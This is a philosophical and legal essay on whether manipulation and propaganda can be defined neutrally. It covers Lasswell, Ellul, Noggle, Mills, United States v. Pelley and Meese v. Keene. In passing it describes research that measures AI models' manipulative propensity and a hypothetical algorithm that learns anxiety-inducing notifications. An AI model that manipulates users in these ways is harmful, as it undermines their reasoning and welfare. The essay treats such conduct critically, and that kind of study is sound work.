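# Defining manipulation by intent or by effect, and whether a neutral definition is possible

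## What a definition of manipulation has to do

Manipulation is a kind of influence on what people believe, feel or do. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives the person being influenced evidence and reasons to weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. The encyclopedia entry *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) illustrates the contrast with two people who want Valerie's money but aren't trying to manipulate her. A robber coerces her by making her choose between her money and her life, while a charity worker tries to persuade her by pointing out her moral reasons to help people in need.

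Much everyday influence fits neither description. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), the philosopher Robert Noggle imagines that Irving wants Tonya to do one thing while she plans to do another, and that reasoning with her has failed. Noggle lists ten tactics Irving might try next, including making her feel guilty about her preference (a guilt trip), making her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his (gaslighting), nagging her, and exaggerating the advantages of what he wants. Each of these could reasonably count as manipulation, although Noggle allows that the details matter. Making Tonya feel guilty about her plan is perhaps not manipulative if the plan is seriously immoral.

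Defining manipulation as all influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion would include things hardly anyone objects to. Todd gives the example of wearing cologne on a date, which is meant to affect the other person's feelings and gives them nothing to reason about. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that such a definition is only as clear as the notions it excludes, and the notion of coercion has unclear boundaries. Kiener, in *Coercion*, describes it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Manipulation* (2025), starts from actual or threatened force but also counts an employer who threatens to fire anyone who will not work on Saturdays. Sunstein points out that people under coercion still have alternatives, since they can pay the fine or go to jail. Whether they are coerced therefore depends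 on which alternatives are acceptable.

Usage also varies. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. In this usage, manipulation is one kind of persuasion, and its opposite is rational persuasion.

Propaganda is organised influence on the attitudes of many people, and people have long disagreed about whether the word implies wrongdoing. The American Historical Association's *What Is Propaganda?* (1944), a wartime pamphlet, reported that experts could not settle on a definition but agreed that the term covers more than influence with bad ends or deceitful methods. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda*, a philosophical article, argues that political propaganda is negative, disagreeing with recent theorists who think it can be neutral or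 even good.

### Which influences are manipulative, and when they are wrong

According to Noggle, a theory of manipulation has two questions to answer. The identification question is which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong, and why. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, similarly separates the precise meaning of the word from the moral status of what it refers to.

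The evaluation question has several possible answers. Manipulation might be absolutely wrong, whatever the consequences. It might be pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong in one respect, though other considerations can outweigh it. Or it might be only prima facie wrong, meaning there is a presumption against it that some situations cancel altogether. Noggle illustrates the difference with an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, the interrogator should not have done it. If it is pro tanto wrong, saving lives may justify it, but a non-manipulative method would have been morally better if he had one. If it is prima facie wrong and the bomb cancels the presumption, he had no moral reason to prefer such a method.

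How to define manipulation and how wrong it is are distinct questions, but an answer to one limits the answers to the other. Suppose someone defines manipulation as all influence besides rational persuasion and coercion, and also holds that manipulation is absolutely wrong. Then, coercion aside, rational persuasion is the only legitimate way to influence anybody, and even wearing cologne to influence someone is wrong. Few people would accept this, so most have to give up either the broad definition or the strict moral view.

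### Mind, method and result

The identification question remains open on basic points. In *Manipulation*, a review of a collection of essays on the subject, Harrison (2015) asked whether manipulation has to involve wrongdoing or deception, and whether it has to be intentional. Theorists have looked for the defining feature in the influencer's mind, the method, or the effect on the target.

Under an intent-based definition, whether influence counts as manipulation depends on what the influencer aims at or has in mind. Under a means-based definition, it depends on how the influence works, for instance whether it is hidden, tricks the target or puts pressure on them. Under an effect-based definition, it depends on what happens to the target's beliefs, decisions, behaviour or welfare.

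One of Sunstein's examples shows how far definitions based on intent, means and effect can diverge over a single remark. A father wants his adult child to visit him in a remote part of California. He says that he raised the child for all those years, that it was not always fun, and that he may not live much longer. A theorist of intent asks whether he was trying to give an honest reason for visiting or to produce guilt that would settle the matter whatever the reasons. A theorist of means asks whether he misled the child and whether his words worked through guilt or through argument. A theorist of effects asks whether the child felt more guilt than the situation warranted, made a trip that would not otherwise have happened, or ended up worse off.

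Jongepier and Klenk sort the theories somewhat differently. They treat intention separately, reasoning that any requirement of intention would presumably apply to coercion too and so could not distinguish the two. They group the remaining theories into outcome views, process views and norm views. The first two correspond to result and method. On a norm view, manipulation breaches some standard, and philosophers disagree about whose breach it is. Some say the manipulator tries to make the target's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them, as a false belief does. Others say the manipulator breaks a rule of proper influence, for example by not caring whether the chosen method shows the target any good reasons. A norm theorist therefore still has to say whether the breach lies in the influencer's attitude, in the method or in what happens to the target.

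Many definitions draw on more than one of these places. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as influencing people's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating" their capacity to reason. The word "deliberately" refers to the manipulator's state of mind, and the rest of the definition describes the method. The definition doesn't require that the target be harmed.

Incentives are a further candidate for defining manipulation by AI systems. They are one of four axes in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023). The other three, intent, covertness and harm, match mind, method and result. In AI training, an incentive exists when a behaviour raises the system's reward, whether or not anyone wanted that behaviour. For example, a system that recommends videos could have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged.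 Researchers can look for an incentive without first deciding whether the system has a mind.

### What "neutral" can mean

A definition of manipulation can be neutral in any of three senses. It may be non-moralised, so that manipulation is not wrong by definition in the way that murder is. It may contain no evaluative terms, such as "faulty", "inappropriate" or "harmful". Or it may be even-handed, giving the same verdict whichever side is speaking.

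A definition can leave open whether manipulation is wrong and still depend on a value judgment. Sunstein proposes to define manipulation first and judge it afterwards, and allows that a doctor who manipulates a patient to reduce a serious health risk may be doing something good. He rejects the view that "manipulative" is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "kind" and "cruel" do. Yet he expects his own definitions to contain something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong. Similarly, defining a guilt trip as making someone feel inappropriate guilt leaves open whether guilt trips are wrong, but applying the definition requires deciding how much guilt is appropriate.

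Even-handedness depends partly on who is judging, and there is experimental evidence that politics sways people's judgments. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, described five nudges to 462 American adults. A nudge steers people's choices without limiting their freedom or meaningfully changing their material incentives. One of the five was telling people how others behave in the same situation. Some participants read that this could increase low-income people's use of food assistance, and others read that it could increase high-income people's use of tax breaks. The researchers asked everyone to set the example aside and rate the technique in general, including how manipulative it was. Liberals still rated the techniques more favourably after liberal examples, and conservatives after conservative ones. Among people who saw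 no example, politics made no reliable difference. The researchers combined the "manipulative" rating with ratings of support, ethics and coerciveness into one index, so the result reflects general approval more than judgments of manipulation specifically.

### Six test cases

The usual way to test a definition is to try it on cases. It is too broad if it includes an influence that hardly anyone would call manipulative, and too narrow if it excludes a clear instance. Jongepier and Klenk warn that verdicts on these cases may reflect the intuitions of philosophers from rich Western societies, so a single awkward case is weak evidence. The definition's purpose also matters, since a legislator may tolerate imprecision that a philosopher would not. The six cases below combine intention, method and result in different ways. Most adapt examples from Noggle or Sunstein.

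1. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago poses as Othello's friend and deceives him into believing that his wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful. Othello kills her.
2. A father tries to make his adult child feel guilty enough to visit. The child sees what he is doing, feels no guilt and stays at home.
3. A woman sincerely believes that the town's water is poisoned and urges her neighbours not to drink it. The water is safe, and her warning frightens many of them.
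4. An algorithm tries out different notifications and keeps those that hold users online longest. By trial and error it arrives at anxious ones, which no designer chose or foresaw.
5. A government puts graphic pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets. The pictures frighten smokers but tell them nothing new.
6. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend plays on her feelings to keep her from returning, and she stays away.

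The false alarm example adapts a point Sunstein makes about lying. Someone who says something false but believes it is not lying, though they may be negligent, or reckless if they disregard a known risk. Whether sincerity also rules out manipulation depends on the definition.

### Blame, proof and measurement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion but notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, so it also discusses kinds of persuasion that some people consider neutral or beneficial. The choice of definition has practical consequences for anyone who has to act on the distinction.

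The choice between defining manipulation by intent or by effect affects who can be blamed. People normally reserve blame for those who can form intentions, and Jongepier and Klenk note that manipulation seems always to be a reason for blame or praise. They borrow an example from Marcia Baron in which someone apologizes for manipulating another person but says they had no idea they were doing it. The apology sounds odd, and an intent-based definition explains why. Under a purely effect-based definition, the apology isn't odd, and manipulation can occur without anyone being to blame.

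A legal definition also determines what a regulator has to prove. The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative or deceptive AI systems whose "objective or effect" is to distort people's behaviour materially. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), which summarised the draft guidelines on the prohibition, a regulator need not show that any human intended to deceive, but must show, among other things, that significant harm is reasonably likely. Evidence about techniques and their probable results can therefore be enough, whereas a strictly intent-based rule would require evidence of someone's purpose.

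Researchers who want to measure manipulation face the same choice. In nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues measured an AI model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative techniques. They also measured its efficacy, which is how much it changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a group who read information cards and never talked to the model. Propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so a model that looks bad on one measure may look better on the other. The researchers count failed attempts, which add to propensity but not to efficacy, because they think an attempt to subvert someone's reasoning is harmful in itself, and because developers can observe a model's behaviour before they release it. They call the second measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy, since a participant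 who changes their mind after a conversation may have been responding to a good argument.

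## Propaganda as Lasswell and Ellul defined it, and a neutral definition in court

Scholars have argued about neutral definitions of propaganda for about a century. In the 1920s, the American political scientist Harold Lasswell proposed a definition that applies to every side in every cause. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist writing in the 1960s, thought that propaganda harms people whichever side makes it. American courts have faced two practical versions of the dispute: how anyone can show that a text is propaganda, and whether a government insults people when it officially applies the word to them.

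### Lasswell's definition, term by term

In *The Theory of Political Propaganda*, Lasswell (1927) defined propaganda as "the management of collective attitudes by the manipulation of significant symbols". He explained most of these words in the article.

An attitude is a tendency to act according to certain patterns of valuation, that is, to treat some things as good and others as bad. Nobody can observe an attitude directly, so observers infer it from signs. In Lasswell's example, when we say that the voters of a ward resent a Black candidate, we are summarizing how a particular group tends to act towards a particular person in a specific context. A collective attitude is a pattern in what many individuals do, and Lasswell complains that students of society have too often treated collective phenomena as if they existed separately from individuals.

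Significant symbols are things that have a standard meaning in a group. Lasswell lists the raised eyebrow, the clenched fist, the sharp voice and the pungent phrase. People use such symbols to express attitudes they already have, but the propagandist is concerned with how they can strengthen or change attitudes.

Violent intimidation can also shatter collective attitudes, economic coercion can break them up, and military drill can reinforce them. Lasswell reserves the word "propaganda" for the use of symbols, which excludes coercion but includes rational persuasion. Under his definition, the symbols can convey truths or falsehoods, and they need not give the audience any reasons. An accurate and well-argued pamphlet would therefore qualify if someone used it to organise public attitudes. Lasswell ends the article by observing that modern rulers must achieve "by argument and persuasion" most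 of what they once achieved by violence, and he calls the technique for doing so propaganda. Propaganda in this sense differs greatly from manipulation, which philosophers now usually contrast with rational persuasion.

Lasswell also separates propaganda from education. He suggests that if we use "education" for teaching techniques, such as spelling, adding, playing the piano and working a lathe, we are free to use "propaganda" for creating values and attitudes. A lesson meant to make children love their country would then be propaganda, even if every word of it were true. He puts this conditionally, so he is proposing a usage more than reporting one.

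Lasswell distinguishes propaganda from psychiatry by how much the influencer knows about the person. Over a long series of interviews, a psychiatrist learns one person's private stock of meanings and can work with those, while a propagandist has to deal with people as standard members of groups. Iago works on the particular fears of a man he knows well, so he is obviously a manipulator but not a propagandist in this sense. A chatbot that talks with each user separately, as in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, is harder to classify, because Lasswell's distinction reflected what a propagandist in 1927 could find out about a stranger.

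### Whether "management" implies intent

The definition doesn't mention intention, but "management" normally means directing something towards an end, and the rest of the article supports that reading. Lasswell writes that the propagandist's problem is to intensify attitudes favourable to "his purpose", reverse hostile ones, and attract the indifferent or at least keep them from turning hostile. In terms of stimulus and response, he says, the propagandist multiplies the stimuli best calculated to produce the desired responses.

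Lasswell also separates propaganda from deliberation by purpose. He describes deliberation as the search for a solution with no desire to prejudice a particular one in advance, whereas the propagandist cares a great deal about getting a specific solution accepted. He concedes that the most subtle propaganda closely resembles disinterested deliberation. To tell them apart when they are that alike, an observer has to find out what the speaker was trying to do.

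This makes the definition intent-based, but the only intention it requires is to shape attitudes. Propagandists don't have to intend to deceive or harm anyone, or to bypass people's judgement. Under this definition, a government that prints pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets is making propaganda, and so is someone who organises a sincere but mistaken campaign about poisoned water. The algorithm that sends anxiety-provoking notifications, selected by trial and error because they hold users' attention, is a harder case. It affects many people through symbols, but nobody set out to make them anxious, and its designers may not have been trying to manage attitudes.

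One phrase in the article, however, suggests a definition by effect. Lasswell says that significant symbols have both an expressive and a "propagandist function in public life". He doesn't pursue the idea, but a symbol could perform such a function without anyone planning it, for example when people sing a national anthem out of habit and feel more patriotic afterwards.

In the definition, "manipulation" applies to symbols, not people, and has the older sense of skilful handling, as when a chemist manipulates apparatus. The definition's neutral tone depends on this, because "the manipulation of the public" would sound like an accusation. But a few pages later Lasswell calls the propagandist "the practical manipulator of attitudes". In his account of strategy, a propagandist who wants to arouse hostility towards something must present it as an obstacle to the group's hopes and a menace to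 as many of its values as possible, whether or not the menace is real. The definition thus permits deception but doesn't require it.

### The pump handle and the Institute for Propaganda Analysis

Lasswell's best-known defence of neutrality is his remark that propaganda is only a tool, "no more moral or immoral than a pump handle". Writers disagree about its source. Rantanen, in *Lasswell's Propaganda Concept Goes to Court* (2026), cites his 1927 book *Propaganda Technique in the World War*, the USC Center on Public Diplomacy cites a 1937 encyclopedia of the social sciences, and other accounts date it to 1928.

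The comparison suggests that we should judge how propaganda is used rather than propaganda itself. Rantanen quotes two further claims that support this view: that every government, despotic or democratic, relies on propaganda, and that the only effective weapon against propaganda for one policy seems to be propaganda for the alternative. If both are true, objecting to propaganda as such has little practical point. But a universal practice can still do damage. The pump handle is also a convenient example, since pumping water doesn't harm the water. If propaganda works by weakening people's judgement, some of the harm comes from the tool itself, even when it serves a good cause.

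Lasswell knew he was going against ordinary usage. He begins his book by noting that the word "propaganda" had taken on "an ominous clang" in many minds. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy connects this reputation with the First World War, after which people in the countries that had fought were outraged by the lies and atrocity stories their governments had spread. Lasswell's definition was therefore a proposal for how scholars should use the word.

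The Institute for Propaganda Analysis, which began work in 1937, aimed to teach ordinary Americans to recognise and resist propaganda. The definition associated with it appears in a 1939 address by its founder, Clyde Miller, and a University of Illinois list of definitions reproduces the wording. Miller defined propaganda as an expression of opinion or action that individuals or groups have "deliberately designed" to influence the opinions or actions of others, with reference to predetermined ends.

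Miller's wording makes explicit the intention that Lasswell only implied with "management". It also drops the reference to collective attitudes, which makes it far too broad, because influence on a single person now counts. A father who tells his adult child that he may not live much longer, hoping for a visit, has expressed an opinion deliberately designed to influence someone towards a predetermined end. So has anyone who writes to a friend recommending a candidate. The wording isn't derogatory, but the Institute didn't treat propaganda as a neutral tool. One of its bulletins called the world the victim of "subtle and ceaseless propaganda" that suppresses, exaggerates and distorts. It prescribed education as the remedy, whereas Lasswell saw education simply as a different activity.

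Requiring deliberate design is useful for teaching people to look for a propagandist, but less so if much of the influence comes from people who don't know they are exerting it. The psychologist Leonard Doob (1935) gave the example of teachers who condemn the idea of sudden social change. They may believe they are explaining part of the truth, yet they influence students by the same means that public utility companies used in their campaign for private ownership. Doob was willing to call such teachers propagandists, but he distinguished them psychologically from people who deliberately spread material for themselves or a client.

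Most later writers followed Miller and required an aim. Four of the seventeen definitions on the Illinois list use "deliberate" or "deliberately", and most of the others refer to an attempt, an effort or a purpose.

### Ellul's definition and his wider theory

Ellul's book appeared in French as *Propagandes* in 1962 and in English as *Propaganda* in 1965. His working definition of propaganda is a set of methods that an organised group uses to get a mass of individuals to take part, actively or passively, in its actions. The group first unifies them through "psychological manipulation" and incorporates them in an organisation.

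Ellul's propagandist seeks participation, whereas Lasswell's wanted to manage attitudes. Ellul thought that modern propaganda tries less to change people's ideas than to get them to act, partly because someone who has already acted will look for reasons to justify it. In his definition the propagandist also manipulates people, rather than symbols as in Lasswell's. Ellul's definition is narrow because it requires an organisation. A one-off poster campaign that asks people to boil their water would easily meet Lasswell's definition, but it hardly incorporates anyone into an organisation.

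Ellul then describes sociological propaganda, which his own definition doesn't seem to cover. In the more familiar political propaganda, a government, party or pressure group deliberately chooses its methods to change the public's behaviour in fairly precise ways. Sociological propaganda is the spread of a whole way of life through films, advertising, schooling and social services, and mostly nobody designs it. Ellul's example is an American film producer who doesn't intend to make propaganda but has absorbed the American way of life and expresses it in the film without realising. Audiences then absorb it in turn. Doob's teachers would also belong in this category.

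The two parts of the theory seem incompatible as written. The definition requires an organised group that wants something, and the film producer neither belongs to such a group nor wants what it wants. One solution is to limit the definition to political propaganda. Another is to drop the reference to what the group wants and define propaganda by its effects, but then it is hard to say what isn't propaganda, because nearly every film expresses its maker's culture. The category still usefully describes something real, because a definition that requires deliberate design excludes influences of this kind, however large they are.

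Ellul also argues that propaganda damages people whatever its ends, because it hardens their prejudices, weakens their independent judgement and leaves them in need of more propaganda. Since the method causes these effects, propaganda for democracy produces them as much as propaganda for a dictatorship does. A democracy that defends itself with propaganda teaches its citizens habits that are bad for democracy. This directly contradicts Lasswell's pump handle remark.

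Ellul supports the claim mostly with historical examples and interpretation, and his own theory makes it hard to test. To measure the harm, a researcher would need a baseline, such as a comparable population that had escaped propaganda. If sociological propaganda pervades every modern society, no such population exists. Researchers could still compare people with more and less exposure to a particular campaign, but that would test that campaign's effects and not Ellul's general thesis about what propaganda does to people.

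The preface to Ellul's book only partly fits the moral conception of propaganda that commentators often attribute to him, in contrast with Lasswell's neutral one. Ellul complains there that people who regard propaganda as an evil find it difficult to study, and he wants to set ethical judgement aside until he has examined how propaganda works. He also thinks modern states cannot do without it, but adds that showing something to be necessary doesn't show it to be legitimate. He takes the necessity of propaganda as evidence of its power, which he plainly regards as a threat to human beings.

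Someone could accept Ellul's definition and still believe that propaganda for a just war is justified, so the definition isn't moralised in the way that "murder" is. Ellul's condemnation of propaganda rests on a further claim about its effects, which could turn out to be false. The definition's wording is less neutral, because "psychological manipulation" already suggests something improper, and Ellul needs the phrase to separate propaganda from other ways of recruiting people. It is fair to call his conception critical, but calling it moral suggests that he reached his conclusion by definition, which he was trying to avoid.

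### Later definitions

In 1948 Doob tried a different way of dealing with value judgements. He defined propaganda as an attempt to affect people's personalities and control their behaviour towards ends that a society at a particular time considers unscientific or of doubtful value. A historian could apply this definition without sharing the society's values, because they would only need to know what people thought at the time. But what counts as propaganda would then change with public opinion. A campaign for a cause that nearly everyone supports could never be propaganda, even if it consisted entirely of lies, and a leaflet could become propaganda ten years after it was written because opinion had changed.

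In 2013 the philosopher Randal Marlin defined propaganda by its method instead, as organised communication that is meant to change what a large audience believes, does or feels, and that works by bypassing or suppressing each person's rational, adequately informed judgement. This corrects the breadth of Lasswell's definition by excluding accurate, well-argued pamphlets, and it drops Ellul's requirement that the audience end up in an organisation. But whoever applies the definition has to decide when judgement is adequately informed. People who disagree about a policy may well disagree about how much the public needs to know about it, and therefore about whether a campaign is propaganda.

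The philosopher Jason Stanley defined propaganda in 2015 as manipulation of the rational will to close off debate. His main correction to the common view is that propaganda can be true and sincere. His example is a politician in the United States who announces that there are Muslims among us. The statement is true, and the politician may sincerely believe that it is worth saying, but it implies that Muslims are a danger and makes a fair discussion harder. On this view, a propagandist can have no intention to deceive, because a flawed ideology has shaped what seems to them worth saying.

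Marlin and Stanley both define propaganda as defective in some way, which brings the technical meaning closer to the ordinary one. But they give up what Lasswell wanted, a term that scholars could apply to their own government's campaigns without accusing it of anything.

### Lasswell's method in court

Lasswell's definition does not specify how to prove that a magazine or book is propaganda. He worked on this problem for the US Department of Justice, which commissioned him to analyse suspect documents and sometimes called him as an expert witness. Rantanen traces his quantitative content analysis, the systematic counting of themes and symbols in texts, to cases he helped to prepare between 1939 and 1941. These included the prosecutions of the company Bookniga in 1939 and of Friedrich Ernst Auhagen in 1941. The department won more than fifty cases against foreign propaganda between 1939 and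 1944.

Lasswell's research group drew up a series of tests that he hoped courts would adopt as standard. The avowal test checks whether a publication explicitly identifies itself with one side of a controversy. The parallel test sorts its statements by theme and compares them with the output of a known propaganda channel. The consistency test checks whether a stream of communication fits the declared aims of one side. The tests examine only the text, not the writer's intent or the effect on readers, although Lasswell distinguished propaganda from deliberation by the speaker's purpose. Rantanen cites a later warning from the communication researcher Bernard Berelson that nothing guarantees that the meanings an analyst finds on the surface of a text are those the writer intended or those that different readers understood.

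*United States v. Pelley* (1942), decided by the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, shows how a court could use such evidence. William Dudley Pelley had founded the Silver Shirts, a nationwide organisation, and admired Hitler's regime. His magazine, the *Galilean*, had between 1,200 and 1,500 subscribers. After the United States entered the war, it published claims that the country was bankrupt and that nobody in America felt the slightest enthusiasm for the fighting. Prosecutors charged Pelley under a law against making false statements in wartime with intent to interfere with the armed forces or to help the enemy.

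The government divided Axis propaganda into fourteen themes, and Lasswell compared the magazine with them. He testified that its 157 articles contained 1,240 relevant statements. Of these, 1,195 (about 96 per cent) were consistent with the German themes and suggested copying.

The appeal judges thought this evidence helped to show both what Pelley intended and that he had made false statements. The second use is puzzling, because a statement can agree with German propaganda and still be true. The prosecution used other evidence to prove that statements were false. A banker testified about the nation's assets and liabilities, and travelling salesmen described the public mood they had found on the road.

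The count works better as evidence of intent, but it isn't enough by itself. A writer who had reached the same opinions independently would have scored just as high as one who copied them. The prosecutors could also point to Pelley's political activities before the war and to a large collection of German, Italian and Japanese propaganda in his home. This evidence made copying the more likely explanation.

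Pelley and his co-defendants objected that nobody had shown harm to the war effort. The judges replied that the law punished the attempt whether or not it succeeded, and that success might be hard or impossible to prove. They also thought it hardly conceivable that anyone would publish such material in wartime except to weaken other citizens' resolve. The rule was about intent, but the court inferred that intent largely from the magazine's contents and likely effect. The jury had convicted Pelley, and he received a fifteen-year sentence.

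Counting themes can be even-handed in that the analyst applies the same procedure to every text, but the result depends on which themes the analyst looks for. Lasswell compared the *Galilean* with German propaganda because Germany was the enemy, and an analyst with a list of British themes would have picked out different American magazines. By then Lasswell was no longer detached. Rantanen quotes him as saying that it is particularly necessary "to identify enemies of democracy" in a period of crisis.

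### Meese v. Keene

The prosecutors in Pelley's case had to prove intent and falsehood. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, which used the word "propaganda", required neither. It made people who spread propaganda in the United States for foreign principals register with the government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)*, the act was meant to combat hidden foreign influence by exposing it to a "spotlight of pitiless publicity".

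In 1942 Congress added a definition of "political propaganda", which the lawyer Farrokh Jhabvala (1987) reprints in full in *The "Political Propaganda" Label Under FARA*. The main part covers any communication that is "reasonably adapted to" influence the American public, or that is spread by someone who believes or intends that it will do so. The influence must either concern the interests or policies of a foreign government or party, or the foreign policy of the United States, or promote racial, religious or social dissension. A separate part covers advocacy of violent conflict in other American republics.

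The main part of the definition joins likely effect, belief and intention with "or", so any one of them is enough. It covers an exhibitor who doesn't want to change anybody's mind but believes a film will do so. An exhibitor who has never thought about it is covered if the film is of a kind that would influence people. A clumsy film that persuades nobody is covered if someone intended it to persuade. The definition applies regardless of whether the film is accurate or how it influences its audience, and the phrase "in any other way influence" covers honest argument. In this respect it is as broad as Lasswell's definition. The EU's AI Act similarly uses "or" in "objective or effect", though as part of a prohibition with further conditions.

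In the autumn of 1982 the Justice Department reviewed five Canadian films and decided that three were political propaganda. *Acid From Heaven* and *Acid Rain: Requiem or Recovery* were about acid rain, and *If You Love This Planet* was about the medical effects of nuclear war. The National Film Board of Canada, which distributed them in the United States, had to attach a disclosure statement and report which theatres and organisations showed them, when, and to how many people. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show the films without the public seeing him as someone who spread propaganda, so he sued to stop the government from calling them "political propaganda".

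#### The evidence that the word was a slur

Keene's lawyers collected evidence about what people understand by the term. The Gallup Organization carried out a survey, designed by a leading pollster, about politicians who screen foreign films with this official classification. The public's reaction was "overwhelmingly negative". Doob, by then an emeritus professor at Yale, said that the label denigrated the films and suggested deceit, unfair methods and some manipulation of the audience. Edwin Newman, who headed the usage panel of the *American Heritage Dictionary*, said that calling something propaganda amounted to saying it wasn't worth considering. The government submitted no affidavits in reply and relied on the statutory definition and the dictionary.

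The district court decided for Keene. Judge Ramirez accepted the expert evidence and also found, from the history of the Act, that Congress had chosen the term to denigrate the material. In *Block v. Meese*, a parallel case about the same films, a federal appeals court decided for the government. Judge Antonin Scalia wrote that the statutory term agreed with the dictionary and did not imply that the films contained half-truths. He argued that even if the label did express disapproval, the government was entitled to take part in public debate like anyone else. Jhabvala, writing before the Supreme Court ruled, objected that adding your own voice to a debate is different from stigmatising someone else's. He also noted that Scalia admitted the neutral meaning would cover the government's own communications, yet preferred not to apply the label to them.

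#### What the Supreme Court decided

In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision that had favoured Keene. Justice Stevens wrote for a majority of five, three justices dissented in part, and Scalia, who had since joined the Court, took no part. The majority held that the Act's use of the term was "neutral, evenhanded, and without pejorative connotation". The Act's definition of political propaganda covered slanted and misleading advocacy, but also materials that are completely accurate and deserve the highest respect. The Act required extra information, which exhibitors could supplement with their own, but did not ban or edit the films. The majority thought this information helped the public evaluate what it saw. The definition had existed since 1942 without any evidence that misunderstanding had kept a significant number of foreign films off the screen.

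In the same judgment, the Court accepted that the label threatened to harm Keene. He had to show a real injury to bring the case, and the justices relied on uncontradicted affidavits that showing the films would substantially harm his chances of re-election. This is consistent with the Court's finding that the word had no pejorative connotation, because that finding rested on the Act's definition, while the harm depended on how voters would understand the word. According to the majority, the district court erred by relying on possible public misunderstanding instead of what the Act said, required or prohibited.

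Jhabvala had anticipated this argument and thought it must fail. The Act was meant to inform the public, but if people took "political propaganda" to mean something quite different from the statutory definition, the term misinformed them, and the statute's neutral definition did nothing to correct that. Applying the label to friendly countries, or to films that agreed with American policy, would add to the confusion. A notice reading "Made in Canada" would have disclosed the source without the pejorative label. The dissenting justices shared the concern about stigma, and the Los Angeles Times' *Justices See No Threat of Censorship to Foreign Ideas* reported their view that the classification would taint the films' message.

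Some facts weaken Keene's side of the argument. The disclosure statement on the films did not contain the words "political propaganda", and the government had no objection to his removing it before a showing. Viewers would normally have come across the term in the news, although government press releases and letters to newspapers had helped to put it there. The majority could reasonably say that the Act itself placed little burden on his speech, but that doesn't show that the word was neutral. The only evidence of how Americans understood the term came from Keene, and all of it suggested that they did not hear it as neutral.

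A deputy attorney general had written to a member of Congress recommending a more neutral term, such as political "advocacy" or "information". The government's *Reply Brief for the Appellants* described the case as one about Congress's power to use particular terminology, and the Court left that power intact. Keene said it was now up to Congress to put things right. Morton Halperin of the American Civil Liberties Union regretted the outcome but called the decision very narrow because it was restricted to the terms of this Act.

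In the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, Congress replaced "political propaganda" with "informational materials" almost everywhere in the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Federal Register, 1999). The duty to register and to disclose the foreign source remained.

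## Definitions by intent

Pelley's prosecutors had to prove a hostile purpose, whereas under the Foreign Agents Registration Act an exhibitor's belief about a film's influence could alone be enough. Philosophers who define manipulation by intent also disagree about which mental state a manipulator must have. Some require an attempt to make the other person go wrong, while others would include people who don't realise what they are doing.

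### Aiming to lead someone astray

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) gives the most demanding definition, which is also one of the most influential. It defines manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions" to fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones relevant to their situation. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the circumstances and draw attention to what matters most. Because hardly anyone meets these ideals, Noggle specifies that a manipulator tries to make people fall further short of them.

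This definition covers methods that have little else in common. Iago draws Othello's attention to a misplaced handkerchief and lets him reach the wrong conclusion. Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, that he could turn the stones into bread. Satan tells no lie, but he hopes to make Christ's desire to eat stronger than Christ's judgement that he should keep fasting. In another of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off. Her worry is reasonable but has nothing to do with the holidays. Jack brings it up so that anxiety will make her easier to bully.

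A person can mislead someone without wishing them harm. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a workshop paper by the philosopher Kate Manne, discusses the film *Amélie*, whose heroine convinces a widow that the husband who abandoned her had wanted to reconcile before he died. Amélie wants to make the widow happy, but she does it by giving her a false belief.

Noggle's definition does not count people as manipulators if they use the same methods to move someone in what they think is the right direction. He calls this non-rational counselling. For example, someone may describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, or a psychologist may use conditioning to give patients desires that fit the patients' own beliefs about what they have reason to do. The woman who sincerely warns her neighbours about the water isn't a manipulator either. Nor are the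 officials who put pictures of diseased smokers on cigarette packets, if they think the fear is in proportion to the danger. Tonya's friend is harder to classify. He is bringing her desires back into line with her own decision if he vividly reminds her why she left her partner, but he is manipulating her if he makes her more afraid than he thinks she has reason to be, even though he means well.

### Offering reasons one believes to be bad

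In 1995, the philosopher Claudia Mills defined a manipulator as someone who tries to change people's beliefs and desires by offering them "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", and who knows that they are bad or faulty (quoted in Noggle 2021, *Manipulation in Politics*).

Mills requires manipulators to know that the reasons they offer are bad, while Noggle requires them to aim to lead someone astray. A campaigner might use a misleading statistic because audiences respond to it, though she would be just as happy to win with a good argument. It is debatable whether she is trying to lead anyone astray, but she clearly meets Mills's definition because she knows what is wrong with the statistic. According to Mills, manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it justifies anything.

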